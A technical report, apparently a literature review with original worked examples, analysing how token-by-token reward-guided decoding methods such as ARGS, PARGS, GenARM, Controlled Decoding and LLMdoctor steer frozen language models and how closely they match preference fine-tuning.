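With the original scores, the two rules nearly agree. Neither can promote D, which would have a probability of 0.293 if the correction covered all four tokens. Lowering the three scores by 4 has no effect under the masked rule, because the common factor cancels. Under the unmasked rule, it makes D the most likely token, with a probability of 0.53. D gains only because the correction lowers the other three tokens together, without using D's own score.

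The absolute level of the scores therefore matters under unmasked top-k, but Bradley-Terry training does not determine it. Reward models differ widely in this level. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, greedy replies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged −1.13 under one reward model and 13.25 under another, on different sets of prompts. Subtracting 1 from all of RAD's rewards would change nothing under its masked rule, but under an unmasked rule at β = 50, one of the strengths that Deng and Raffel tested, it would multiply the odds of every excluded token against every candidate by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹.

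The problem is less serious for CARD for two reasons. First, CARD decodes greedily, and under greedy decoding the two rules choose the same token whenever at least one top-k token has a score of zero or more, because that token's base logit is already higher than that of every excluded token. In the example, D becomes the greedy choice only after a subtraction of 3.1. Second, CARD's training loss is defined on the steered probabilities, so training can help set the zero point of the scores, which it doesn't do for a reward model trained separately.

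A simple fix is also available for the unmasked rule, which is to first subtract from the k scores the constant that keeps the top-k set's total probability at its base value. In the example, the constant is 0.94 and the resulting probabilities are 0.196, 0.320, 0.434 and 0.050. Steering then redistributes probability within the set and leaves the probability of every excluded token unchanged, so adding the same constant to all the original scores no longer has any effect.

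At β = 0, the unmasked rule reduces to the base model, while the masked rule reduces to ordinary top-k sampling from it (with probabilities 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158 in the example). Comparing masked steering with the untruncated base model therefore mixes the effect of steering with the effect of excluding tokens outside the top k.

### Tokens that steering cannot reach

The masked rule can never produce a token outside the base model's top k, whatever the strength β or the preference score. Such a token remains possible under the unmasked rule, but raising β doesn't favour it for matching the preference better.

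The loss is usually small in the middle of a sentence, where there are many ways to say the same thing. It is largest at the first word of a response, which often determines the kind of answer that follows. In one of Khanov and colleagues' examples, a parent asks how to teach addition to a struggling son. The unsteered reply opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" and goes on to say that it isn't a teacher. The steered reply, with k = 10, opens with "Sure" and suggests working through practice problems together. The reward model could score "Sure" only because it was among the ten most likely first tokens.

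If the top-k set excludes every token that could begin a refusal, the model might still begin with "Sure" and refuse later in the sentence, provided the tokens it needs are in the set at those steps. But it can produce an exact wording only if every token is in the set at its step. If each token of an ideal 128-token reply has a 99% chance of being in the set, independently of the others, the whole reply is reachable only 28% of the time.

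The choice of model for ranking the tokens therefore matters. Song and colleagues use a model fine-tuned on text from a group of similar users, so phrases typical of the group are more likely to make the list than under the original model. The main ARGS experiments also used a base model that had been fine-tuned, in this case on preferred replies. When Khanov and colleagues steered the original LLaMA-7B instead, the average reward rose from 3.98 to 5.03, a larger relative gain than on the fine-tuned version, but still below the 5.73 that the fine-tuned version reached without steering. A poorer list of candidates may be part of the reason, though fine-tuning also improves the logits of the tokens on the list.

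### How much the choice of k matters

Khanov and colleagues concluded that a large number of candidates may not be necessary, because results for k = 10 and k = 40 differed only slightly in the ARGS strength sweep.

For greedy decoding at moderate strength, this is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. If the most likely token has a probability of 60% and a low-ranked candidate has 0.1%, their logits differ by 6.4, so at a strength of 1.5 the candidate needs a reward 4.3 points higher to overtake it. Steering raised the average reward of whole replies by only 1.1 points, so a lead of 4.3 from a single token would be exceptional.

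The comparison doesn't show that the tokens outside the list are unimportant, because both settings exclude almost the whole vocabulary, and an average over complete replies would hide a few cases where one missing token mattered a great deal. A result for greedy decoding also doesn't carry over to sampling, where a token can appear without having the highest sum.

*SyRuP* tests a wider range of k and uses an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, to rate the replies of a steered Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1 to 5. On the held-out prompts, the average rating was 3.90 at k = 3, 3.96 at k = 10 and 3.89 at k = 100. These differences are hardly larger than noise, and on the development prompts used to choose k, k = 10 beat k = 50 by only 0.003. The weight on the learned reward had a much larger effect: raising it from 0.05 to 1 cut the held-out rating from 3.96 to 1.42.

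The tokens that steering selected help to explain this. About a tenth of them were not ranked first under the base model or either steering signal, and the average rank of these tokens under the base model was 2.45. Most of the useful alternatives seem to be near the top of the base model's list, although with k = 10 the count could not have included any token ranked below tenth.

Under sampling, by contrast, Deng and Raffel found that raising k from 20 to 50 in RAD barely changed toxicity but made the text less fluent. At β = 50, the average toxicity of the worst continuation was 0.183 with either k, while perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, rose from 13.1 to 17.6. Most of that rise was not due to steering, since the gap was nearly as large at β = 10. At β = 300, the gap widened, with perplexity at 20.0 for k = 20 and 32.8 for k = 50, so strong steering does draw more heavily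 on unlikely tokens.

Sentiment was harder to change. The table shows what happened when they gave GPT-2 Large prompts with positive openings and steered it toward negative continuations:

| β | Still positive, k = 20 | Still positive, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 67% | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 57% | 45% | 15.4 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 36% | 17.8 | 26.5 |
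| 40 | 47% | 32% | 20.3 | 30.9 |
| 50 | 45% | 30% | 22.8 | 35.9 |
| 60 | 45% | 29% | 25.5 | 40.1 |

With k = 20, the share of positive continuations levels off at about 45%, and increasing β further only makes the text less fluent. This is consistent with running out of candidates, because a larger β has no better token to promote once the procedure nearly always picks the best of the 20. With k = 50, the share falls below 30%.

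The larger list does better only at perplexities above about 23, where the two are level. At a perplexity of about 18, k = 20 does better, leaving 50% of continuations positive compared with 67% for k = 50. A small k therefore suits moderate steering, and a larger one helps when the target is far from what the base model would have written. This probably also explains the toxicity result, since the top 20 tokens usually include an inoffensive next word.

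### Cut-offs that adapt to the model's confidence

A fixed k admits the same number of tokens whether the base model's probability is concentrated on one token or spread over many. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, k = 3 admits two tokens with a probability of only 0.01 each. When a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.01, k = 10 excludes ninety that are as probable as the ten it keeps.

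One alternative is to keep every token whose probability is at least a fraction α of the top token's. At α = 0.1, the near-certain step then has one candidate, and the step with a hundred equally likely tokens has a hundred. In the four-token example, α = 0.2 keeps A, B and C, the same set as k = 3, while α = 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.05, which is just low enough to include D. The rule keeps tokens whose logits are within log(1/α) of the top token's, which is 2.3 for α = 0.1. At β = 1 under greedy choice, any candidate can therefore overtake the top token if its score is more than 2.3 higher.

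Another adaptive rule is top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. OPAD, a baseline in *SyRuP*, sets p to 0.8, which would keep only A and B in the four-token example. SyRuP performed better than OPAD, but the two methods also steer with different scores, so the result is weak evidence about which cut-off works better.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* provides the most direct test. Its method picks the highest-scoring token among those that pass an α threshold. Averaged over three preference datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, performance peaked at α between about 0.1 and 0.2. The paper then kept α at 0.1 for six datasets and four models, and the method got a higher average reward than every alternative in the main comparison. This is good evidence that one setting can transfer, but weaker evidence about steering by addition,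 because the method drops the base logit after selecting the candidates and relies on the threshold alone to keep the text coherent. The sweep also varied α rather than the type of cut-off, so it doesn't show whether a fraction works better than a well-chosen k. Since k mattered little in SyRuP's sweep, using a fraction instead may improve greedy additive steering only slightly. Sampling could benefit more, because unlikely candidates damage fluency there.

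Like the entropy gate, an adaptive cut-off can prevent correction when the base model is confident in a bad token. If the base model gives "Sure" a 97% probability as the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, no other token can pass the cut-off at α = 0.1. A fixed k of 10 would at least let the reward model compare "Sure" with nine other openings.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* reduces this risk by measuring the threshold on the model after preference fine-tuning, which may already have made a refusal more likely. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measures it on a copy of the model fine-tuned for the individual user, so the user's habitual words can remain candidates even where the general model would have excluded them. Both approaches need a fine-tuned model at every step. A developer who has only a frozen base model and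 a separate reward model is better off with a fixed k if they expect the base model to be confidently wrong.

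## What the score for a single token should measure

The strength and the top-k restriction apply to steering scores that have already been defined. Chittepu and colleagues point out that token-level methods share the additive rule and differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score. Defining it is difficult because people compare finished responses, but steering needs a score for the next token of an unfinished one. For example, people can't judge whether "The" is a better first word than "A" without knowing what comes after it.

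Some methods score the text so far with the candidate appended, and others score only what the candidate adds. Under masked top-k the two are equivalent, because all candidates at a step follow the same text and the reward for that text cancels. However, the methods below can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders.

### Scoring unfinished text as if it were finished

ARGS takes the simplest approach and scores partial responses with a reward model trained on whole responses using the Bradley-Terry loss. This assumes that a model that ranks whole responses well also ranks partial ones well.

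Rashid and colleagues proved that the training doesn't guarantee this. A reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses may assign any value at all to a partial response. To see why, write the reward of a response as the sum of the rewards of its tokens. Training on whole responses constrains only the total, and many sets of token rewards add up to the same total. Here are three for a four-token response with a reward of 2:

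| Token rewards | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Misleading at first | −3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The loss cannot distinguish between different ways of dividing the same total reward among a response's tokens. Rashid and colleagues give the example of putting all the reward on the last token. Steering would then leave every earlier token at its base probability, so a 128-token reply would get no guidance for its first 127 tokens. Misleading rewards on early tokens would be worse, because they would steer the model away from the opening of a good response.

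The theorem describes what the loss permits, and a trained network may still apply some of what it learned from finished text to unfinished text. ARGS did raise the average reward of complete replies. To measure how well a reward model judges unfinished text, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, left ten pairs whole, and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, with ten pairs at each length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut ones, which is no better than chance. These percentages are rough because there were so few pairs and ties were left out.

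One remedy is to have the base model complete the response from each candidate token before the reward model scores it. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind called Transfer-Q. To limit computation, it generated only 20 tokens ahead for each of ten candidates, so the reward model often scored unfinished text. Generation still took 17 times as long as with ARGS.

### Training on partial responses

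The more direct remedy is to include partial responses in the training. Deng and Raffel did this for RAD. Their loss compares the attribute label r̂ of a text of l tokens with the model's output rₜ after each token t:

loss = Σₜ t · (rₜ − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

For a four-token text, the errors after successive tokens get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Giving later errors more weight makes sense because more of the text is known by then. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average, so the score of a partial text approaches a weighted average of the labels of training texts that begin with it. Rashid and colleagues mention RAD together with ARGS when they discuss their theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply to a loss that covers every partial text.

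RAD's loss needs a rating for each text, and preference data usually has only comparisons. For their own method, PARGS, Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the Bradley-Terry loss and apply it to the first i tokens of both responses, for many values of i:

loss = −log σ(r(x, first i tokens of preferred response) − r(x, first i tokens of other response))

Each partial response gets the same label as the full response. If a person preferred a reply that opens with "Sure" to one that opens with "I'm", training raises the score of "Sure" relative to "I'm". This may be wrong for a single pair, since the replies may differ in quality only in their last sentence, but the errors average out over many pairs. Rashid and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the score gap between two partial responses gives the probability that a response with the first beginning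 beats one with the second. If replies that begin with "Sure" win 55% of the time against replies that begin with "I'm", the gap should be log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

One number per partial response can only approximate these probabilities. A partial response can end well or badly, so its win rate against another is an average over the possible endings of both. These averages don't generally fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even if the win rates between finished responses do.

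The bigger weakness is a mismatch between training and use. At each step, steering compares texts that differ only in their last token. The two responses in a training pair usually diverge within a few words, and after that the loss compares texts with little in common. Before they diverge, their scores are equal, so those tokens provide no training signal. The scores also depend on how the people or models who wrote the training responses tended to finish them, and the base model may finish them differently.

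*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) uses PARGS outside chat, to steer a frozen model that corrects grammar. Following Rashid and colleagues, it scores partial sentences with a reward model for grammatical corrections. The candidates can be short spans of text as well as single tokens.

### Predicting how the base model would finish

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from the model that will actually write the rest. They define the value of a partial response as the average reward of the finished response if the base model continues from there:

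V(x, partial response) = average of r(x, finished response) over the base model's continuations

The steering score of a token is the value of the text that ends with it. A separate network learns to predict V, and Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train it. In the simpler one, CD-FUDGE, the base model writes a response, an existing reward model scores it, and the network learns to predict that final reward r from every partial response along the way:

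loss = ½ Σₜ (V(x, first t tokens) − r)²

This resembles RAD's loss, but the base model wrote the training responses, so the average that minimises the loss is the value needed for steering. The drawback is that the targets are noisy, because a good opening that happens to end badly gets a low target. Correcting this takes many samples.

CD-Q, the other version, replaces the final reward with the network's own estimate one token later, averaged over the possible next tokens:

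target = Σᵥ p(v) · V(x, first t tokens followed by v)

Suppose the base model continues a partial response with one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the network currently scores the results 1 and 2. The target is then 1.3. At the end of a response, the target is the actual reward, and repeated training steps spread this information back to earlier tokens. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, but it still needs the base model's probabilities to compute the target.

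Both versions therefore tie the scorer to one base model, because a different model would produce different continuations and so change the correct values. Rashid and colleagues conclude that each new base model requires retraining the scorer. Mudgal and colleagues, however, trained a scorer for the smallest PaLM 2 model and used it unchanged with two larger ones, where it still performed about as well as best-of-N sampling. All three models belong to the same family, so the result may not extend to a base model that tends to produce different continuations.

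The definition of V also assumes that steering stops after the current token and the base model writes the rest. Steering actually continues, so a token's score is too low when the base model would usually continue it badly but a steered model could easily recover.

The value is also hard to learn. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the original reward model picked the preferred response 71% of the time, while both versions of the scorer picked it only 63% of the time, even though these responses were complete. When used to steer token by token, V worked well if the reward was the length of the reply, but added little for helpfulness and harmlessness.

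The same scorer did much better when Mudgal and colleagues had the base model write several options for the next block of, say, 32 tokens, kept the one with the highest value, and repeated the process. Shorter blocks generally gave worse results. One likely reason is that a single token usually changes the expected reward by less than the scorer's error, while the differences between blocks are large enough to detect.

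### Rewards that add up token by token

GenARM makes the reward a sum over tokens from the outset. Xu and colleagues train an autoregressive reward model, which has the form of a language model. Given a partial response, it outputs a probability πᵣ for every possible next token, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's reward. The reward of a response is the sum over its tokens, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sums:

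loss = −log σ(βᵣ · Σₜ log πᵣ(token t of preferred response) − βᵣ · Σₜ log πᵣ(token t of other response))

Each πᵣ is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and βᵣ is a constant chosen for training. This is the DPO loss without the terms for the starting model. Because the loss doesn't include a base model, the same reward model can steer different base models.

The theorem on partial responses does not apply here, even though the training data consists of whole responses, as it does for ARGS, because the probabilities at each step must sum to 1. A reward of zero on every token before the last would require the reward model to give each of those tokens a probability of 1 and every rival token a probability of 0. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function on whole responses can be expressed through such token probabilities in only one way, up to a constant for each prompt.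 If we knew the rewards of all possible responses, we could therefore work out the token rewards. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of those responses, so the network's own tendencies still determine much of how the reward is divided among tokens.

In an example from the paper, two replies explain how to deal with people who disagree with you. One recommends respecting their view and using kind words, while the other recommends ignoring their view and using cruel words. The reward model scored "respect" and "kind" high and "ignore" and "cruel" low, although its training labels applied only to complete replies.

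However, the score probably measures how likely the text is as well as how preferable it is, which may help keep the steered text fluent. In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model from a copy of the base model, so before preference training its scores would equal the base model's log-probabilities. Adding them at β = 1 would square every probability, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Training changes the scores, but they probably still depend partly on how likely the text is.

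The scale of the scores also matters. With βᵣ = 0.05, the value used in that experiment, a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1 corresponds to a gap of 20 in log πᵣ, so steering at β = 1 with these scores is equivalent to steering at β = 20 with the Bradley-Terry rewards. *UniARM* (2026) extends autoregressive reward models to several objectives at once.

### The change made by preference tuning

Where a preference-tuned model already exists, it can supply the score. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses the log-ratio of a token's probability after DPO to its probability before. The sum of these scores over a response is the reward that DPO fits to the comparisons, apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each prompt. The training loss is therefore the DPO loss, and no separate reward model is needed. Using this score means assuming that the changes between the two models reflect people's preferences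 rather than side effects of the tuning.

Adding this score at β = 1 to the starting model's logits reproduces the tuned model exactly, because the starting model's log-probability cancels. Moving further in the preferred direction requires a larger β. Emulated fine-tuning uses this additive rule, and it can also add the score to a third model that had no preference training. Alignment-aware decoding needs the tuned model to select its candidates, so it does not steer an untuned model.

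The paper tested emulated fine-tuning with a strength of 4. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork, one of the paper's preference datasets, the average reward was 13.25 for the starting model, 15.57 with emulated fine-tuning and 19.27 with alignment-aware decoding. People comparing responses from a 3-billion-parameter model preferred alignment-aware decoding to emulated fine-tuning 71% of the time. Both methods use the same score, so this difference comes from how they combine it with the model's probabilities. The paper didn't test GenARM's or PARGS's scores, so its results don't show that the log-ratio is better than either of them.

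Replacing the starting model in the ratio with a smaller instruction-tuned Llama cut average reward on another dataset, Argilla, from 5.9 to 2.8 with a 1-billion-parameter model and to 2.5 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A developer therefore needs both the tuned model and the model it was tuned from, and has to run both at every token. Results were mixed with models tuned by PPO, which the paper attributes to PPO not preserving the gap in probabilities that the method relies on.

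### One token, several scores

A small example shows how much these definitions differ. Someone asks for comments on a poem, and the reply can open with "Honestly" or "Thanks". "Thanks" always leads to a polite reply with a reward of 1. "Honestly" leads either to a brush-off with a reward of 0 or to a detailed, useful critique with a reward of 4. The table gives the score of "Honestly" minus the score of "Thanks" after ideal training with unlimited data. It covers two cases. Critiques make up 10% of the "Honestly" replies in the first case and 60% in the second, both in the base model's replies and in the training data.

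| Score | 10% critiques | 60% critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response reward model (ARGS) | any value | any value |
| Average final reward (RAD, Controlled Decoding) | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Win rate of the opening (PARGS) | −0.68 | 0.75 |
| Autoregressive reward model (GenARM), βᵣ = 1 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Log-ratio after DPO, strength 1 | 0.85 | 2.50 |

Replies that open with "Honestly" have an average final reward of 0.4 if 10% of them are critiques, which is 0.6 below the average for replies that open with "Thanks". They beat "Thanks" replies 33.7% of the time, which gives log-odds of −0.68. Both scores therefore steer away from "Honestly", which is right if the base model writes the rest without steering. But if steering continues at β = 1 with accurate scores, it raises the probability of a critique at the next choice from 10% to 86%, and the average reward after "Honestly" becomes 3.4.

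The autoregressive reward model has the opposite bias. Its score for an opening depends on the sum of exp(reward) over all endings, regardless of how likely the base model is to write each one. That sum is 55.6 for "Honestly" and 2.7 for "Thanks", a gap of 3.02 in log terms. The gap would be the same if the base model wrote the critique only once in a thousand times. Steering at β = 1 would then raise the critique's probability to just 5%, and "Honestly" would be a poor choice.

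The log-ratio weights each ending by its probability under the starting model before summing, so it accounts for both the likely endings and the effect of later steering. It does so only for the strength DPO used and the model DPO started from.

None of this settles which score works best in practice, because real scorers are far from ideal. An average that a network learns accurately may be more useful than a better-defined quantity that it learns badly.

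### How the scores compared in experiments

The main comparisons among frozen-model methods use older base models, dating from 2019 to 2023. Rashid and colleagues ran three, on 100 prompts each. GPT-2 Large summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, Llama-2-7B answered HH-RLHF prompts, and Zephyr-7B answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings. The table gives the average reward from a whole-response reward model rather than the one PARGS used for steering. Scores are comparable only within a column.

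| Method | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |

On TL;DR, training on partial responses clearly helped. PARGS led ARGS in reward by 0.79, but ARGS decodes greedily, so the fairest comparison is with greedy PARGS, which led by 0.49. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to the ARGS one 73% of the time, and to the one from Controlled Decoding 75% of the time. On HH-RLHF, the lead over both methods was too small to distinguish from chance. On UltraFeedback it was statistically significant but modest, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS by 42% to 35%, with ties making up the rest.

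PARGS's advantage over ARGS depends on the amount of partial text used in training as well as the form of the loss. With as many partial responses as there were whole responses in the TL;DR dataset, PARGS's average reward was 1.64, hardly above that of ARGS. With 1.5 times as many, it was 2.32, and adding more made little difference.

Controlled Decoding's poor result on TL;DR is weak evidence of how well the method can perform at its best, because Rashid and colleagues used the CD-FUDGE version and applied it token by token. Mudgal and colleagues also found the method least effective for helpfulness and harmlessness when applied this way. In their experiment on reply length, choosing among six blocks at a time with CD-Q did about as well as best-of-N sampling with 50 complete responses, while CD-FUDGE did much worse at choosing blocks because its predictions were noisier.

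In a translation test, an unsteered 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 31.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. ARGS lowered the score to 29.4 and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2. The standard errors were about 3.5 points, so these differences could easily be noise.

Xu and colleagues found a larger gap between GenARM and ARGS. They used the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from the original ARGS experiments, with reward models of the same size, and had GPT-4 compare replies to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. GenARM won 65% of the comparisons and ARGS won 26%. GenARM also beat Transfer-Q, which uses 20-token continuations, by 66% to 28%. Its lead was smaller, 55% to 40%, against CARDS, which uses a whole-response reward model to choose among short segments of text. Scoring longer pieces of text may help a whole-response reward model, as it helped Controlled Decoding.

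ARGS had more trouble with longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, with the Tülu 2 models, it produced gibberish at its usual strength of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the strength to 0.4. GenARM beat ARGS with base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The failure fits the theorem, since errors in the scores of partial responses can accumulate over more steps, but ordinary over-steering could also have caused it.

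The evidence favours training the score for partial responses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that a score trained this way beat ARGS on Qwen3-1.7B. But the evidence doesn't show which form of training is best, because neither Rashid and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared PARGS with GenARM.

### Rewarding only the tokens that matter

In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that GenARM spreads one judgement over every token of a response. The reward model can increase a preferred response's total by raising the scores of neutral words such as "and" or "the", which weakens the signal from the few tokens that people care about. They also argue that the steered model ends up imitating the smaller reward model, which caps its performance. However, Xu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved a 70-billion-parameter base model, which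 is hard to reconcile with a strict cap.

LLMdoctor first looks for the important tokens, using the frozen base model itself. The procedure runs the model on each response in a preference dataset under two different instructions, one to be helpful, accurate and polite, and the other to be less helpful and leave out critical information. For each token it then calculates

Δ = |log(probability under the helpful instruction) − log(probability under the unhelpful instruction)|

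The method divides each Δ by the average Δ for the response, uses tanh to map the result into the range from 0 to 1, and sets values below a threshold to zero. The remaining values become positive rewards if people preferred the response and negative rewards if they didn't. Suppose four tokens have differences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. Dividing by their average of 0.5 gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2, and tanh turns these into 0.20, 0.20, 0.38 and 1.00. With a threshold of 0.5, only the last token gets a reward.

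LLMdoctor relies on the base model's representation of helpfulness matching people's. Taking the absolute value also discards which instruction made a token more likely. A phrase in a preferred response gets a positive reward even if it is much more likely under the unhelpful instruction, because the reward's sign comes from the label of the whole response. In this respect, LLMdoctor makes the same assumption as PARGS.

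A smaller model then learns from these token rewards. During training, every partial response has a weight F, which combines the token rewards so far with a learned estimate of its value. The small model's probability of extending one partial response into a longer one should equal the ratio of their weights. The main loss penalises departures from this rule over every stretch of a response, from token m to token n:

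loss = Σ (log(F(first n tokens) / F(first m tokens)) − log-probability of the tokens in between)²

A 128-token response contains 8,256 contiguous stretches of tokens, whereas the GenARM loss has one term for each pair of responses. A second loss pushes the value estimate for a better next token above the estimate for a worse one by a fixed margin. At decoding time, the small model's log-probabilities are the steering scores, as in GenARM, but the base model's log-probabilities also have a multiplier.

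Shen and colleagues repeated the 300-prompt HH-RLHF comparison with GPT-4o as the judge. LLMdoctor beat GenARM by 58.5% to 34.3% and ARGS by 73.2% to 21.2%. GenARM beat ARGS by 67.5% to 26.5%, close to what Xu and colleagues had found with GPT-4.

They also removed parts of the method and measured each version against the same fine-tuned opponent, counting a tie as half a win. The full method scored 61.0%, compared with 52.3% for GenARM. Without the threshold that sets small token rewards to zero, the score fell to 56.6%, which supports the complaint about diluted rewards. Removing the loss over stretches of text lowered the score more, to 53.2%. Most of the improvement over GenARM therefore seems to come from how the small model learns from the token rewards rather than from restricting those rewards to a few tokens.

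Shen and colleagues also measured how clearly LLMdoctor and GenARM each favoured the actual next token over a plausible alternative from the base model at each step of a preferred response. LLMdoctor's preference was strong from the start, while GenARM's began weaker and grew as the response got longer. They scaled the measurements separately for each method, so the curves are better for showing how each preference changes over a response than for comparing strength between methods. If this pattern holds generally, LLMdoctor has an advantage where the opening matters most, such as when the first few words determine whether a reply will be a refusal.

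## Whether token-by-token steering reproduces the fine-tuned distribution

Preference fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at the reward-tilted distribution q⋆, which reweights whole responses by exp(β · reward). Steering applies the same exponential to one token at a time. It reproduces q⋆ only with one particular score (apart from a constant shared by all candidates), and that score takes too much computation for long responses. Steering can therefore produce different text from fine-tuning, although Xu and colleagues describe GenARM as provably able to guide a frozen model toward any distribution that a conventional reward model could reach under the fine-tuning objective.

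The comparison makes sense only when sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. Greedy decoding produces a single response instead of a distribution, and masked top-k rules out responses that q⋆ can produce.

### The exact token score

The next-token probabilities of q⋆ follow from its whole-response probabilities. For a candidate v, add up q⋆(y | x) over every response y that begins with the text so far followed by v. Then divide by the same sum over every response that begins with the text so far. The constant Z(x) cancels, which leaves

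q⋆(v) = p(v) · W(text so far, then v) / W(text so far)

W(partial response) = average of exp(β · r(x, finished response)) over the base model's continuations

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding log W to a token's logit is therefore the exact correction. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling one token at a time with this correction reproduces q⋆ exactly.

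Controlled Decoding uses the average reward instead. β times the average reward equals the exact score, log W, when the reward is certain, and is lower otherwise. For small β the difference is about β²/2 times the variance of the reward, so log W scores an opening higher than the average does if it might turn out very well.

The exact score also depends on β. The quantity (log W)/β is roughly the average reward when β is small and approaches the highest reachable reward as β grows. A developer who doubles β but keeps the same scores will generally no longer sample from a reward-tilted distribution, even if the scores were exact at the original β.

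### A two-step example

The following example is original to this report. A base model begins with token X or token Y, each with probability 0.5. After X, its continuation has a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0 otherwise. After Y, it always writes the same continuation, which has a reward of 1. At β = 1, W is 0.1 · e² + 0.9 = 1.64 for X and e = 2.72 for Y, so q⋆ begins with X with probability 1.64 / (1.64 + 2.72) = 0.376.

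| Score for the first token | X's score minus Y's | Probability of X | Average reward | Average reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | – | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Exact (log W) | −0.51 | 0.376 | 0.963 | 0.779 |
| Expected reward (Controlled Decoding) | −0.80 | 0.310 | 0.970 | 0.769 |
| Win rate of the opening (PARGS) | −0.78 | 0.315 | 0.969 | 0.771 |
| Zero for unfinished text | 0 | 0.500 | 0.951 | 0.747 |
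| Perfect autoregressive reward model (GenARM) | 1.13 | 0.755 | 0.926 | 0.481 |

The PARGS row assumes that the training responses came from the base model. Zero is one of many scores that a whole-response reward model like the one ARGS uses could give unfinished text. All the steered versions behave the same way at the second token, raising the chance of the good continuation after X from 10% to 45%. They differ only in how often they begin with X.

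The last column shows the fine-tuning objective at β = 1, which q⋆ maximises. Steering with expected reward or win rate comes close to this maximum. Both give a slightly higher average reward than q⋆ but move farther from the base model. Steering with the autoregressive reward model also raises the average reward, but it moves so far from the base model that it does worse on this objective than no steering.

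Expected reward is a poorer substitute at higher strengths. At β = 3, q⋆ begins with X 67% of the time because it now weights the small chance of a reward of 2 so heavily. Scoring by expected reward gives X a probability of only 8%.

### What GenARM's theorem covers

Xu and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it concerns whole responses. For any reward r, they define a distribution πᵣ in which each response's probability is proportional to exp(r). For a given prompt, log πᵣ differs from r only by a constant, so reweighting whole responses by πᵣ gives the same q⋆ as reweighting them by exp(r). In the example, πᵣ assigns probabilities of 0.665 and 0.090 to the two responses that begin with X, and 0.245 to the one that begins with Y. Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities for the same responses (0.05, 0.45 and 0.50) and rescaling once gives X its probability under q⋆, 0.376.

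GenARM's sampler instead multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities and rescales the products to sum to 1 at every step. After Y there is only one continuation, so the products already sum to 1. After X they sum to 0.1 · 0.88 + 0.9 · 0.12 ≈ 0.195, because the continuation more likely under πᵣ is unlikely under the base model. Rescaling divides by this sum, which makes every response that begins with X about five times as likely relative to Y as it is under q⋆, where the small sum lowers the probability of X.

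The rescaling does no harm if the sum is the same for every prefix. It does little harm if the base model is likely to write the continuation that makes an opening attractive. If the base model wrote the good continuation after X 90% of the time, the probability of beginning with X would be 0.713 under q⋆, still 0.755 under GenARM, and 0.690 under expected reward.

An interpretation in the paper's appendix helps explain the error. Under one model of how people form preferences, the token scores correspond to a reinforcement learning problem that rewards high returns and varied choices, but not closeness to the base model. However, a real reward model that started as a copy of the base model may not err as much as the perfect one in the example.

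Steering with the log-ratio between a DPO-tuned model and its starting model avoids the problem at a strength of 1, where it reproduces the tuned model, but not at other strengths. In the example, using the exact log-ratio at double strength gives X a probability of 0.267, while the reward-tilted distribution at β = 2 gives it 0.463.

### The targets of PARGS and Controlled Decoding

Rashid and colleagues state that PARGS does not sample from a single fine-tuned distribution. They prove that its probability for token i is proportional to the optimum of the fine-tuning objective for responses of i tokens, divided by the optimum for responses of i − 1 tokens. In an ordinary language model, both would come from the same distribution, so summing the numerator over the last token would give the denominator, but in PARGS it doesn't. In the example, the optimum for one-token responses begins with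 X with probability 0.315, while the optimum for two-token responses, q⋆, does so with probability 0.376.

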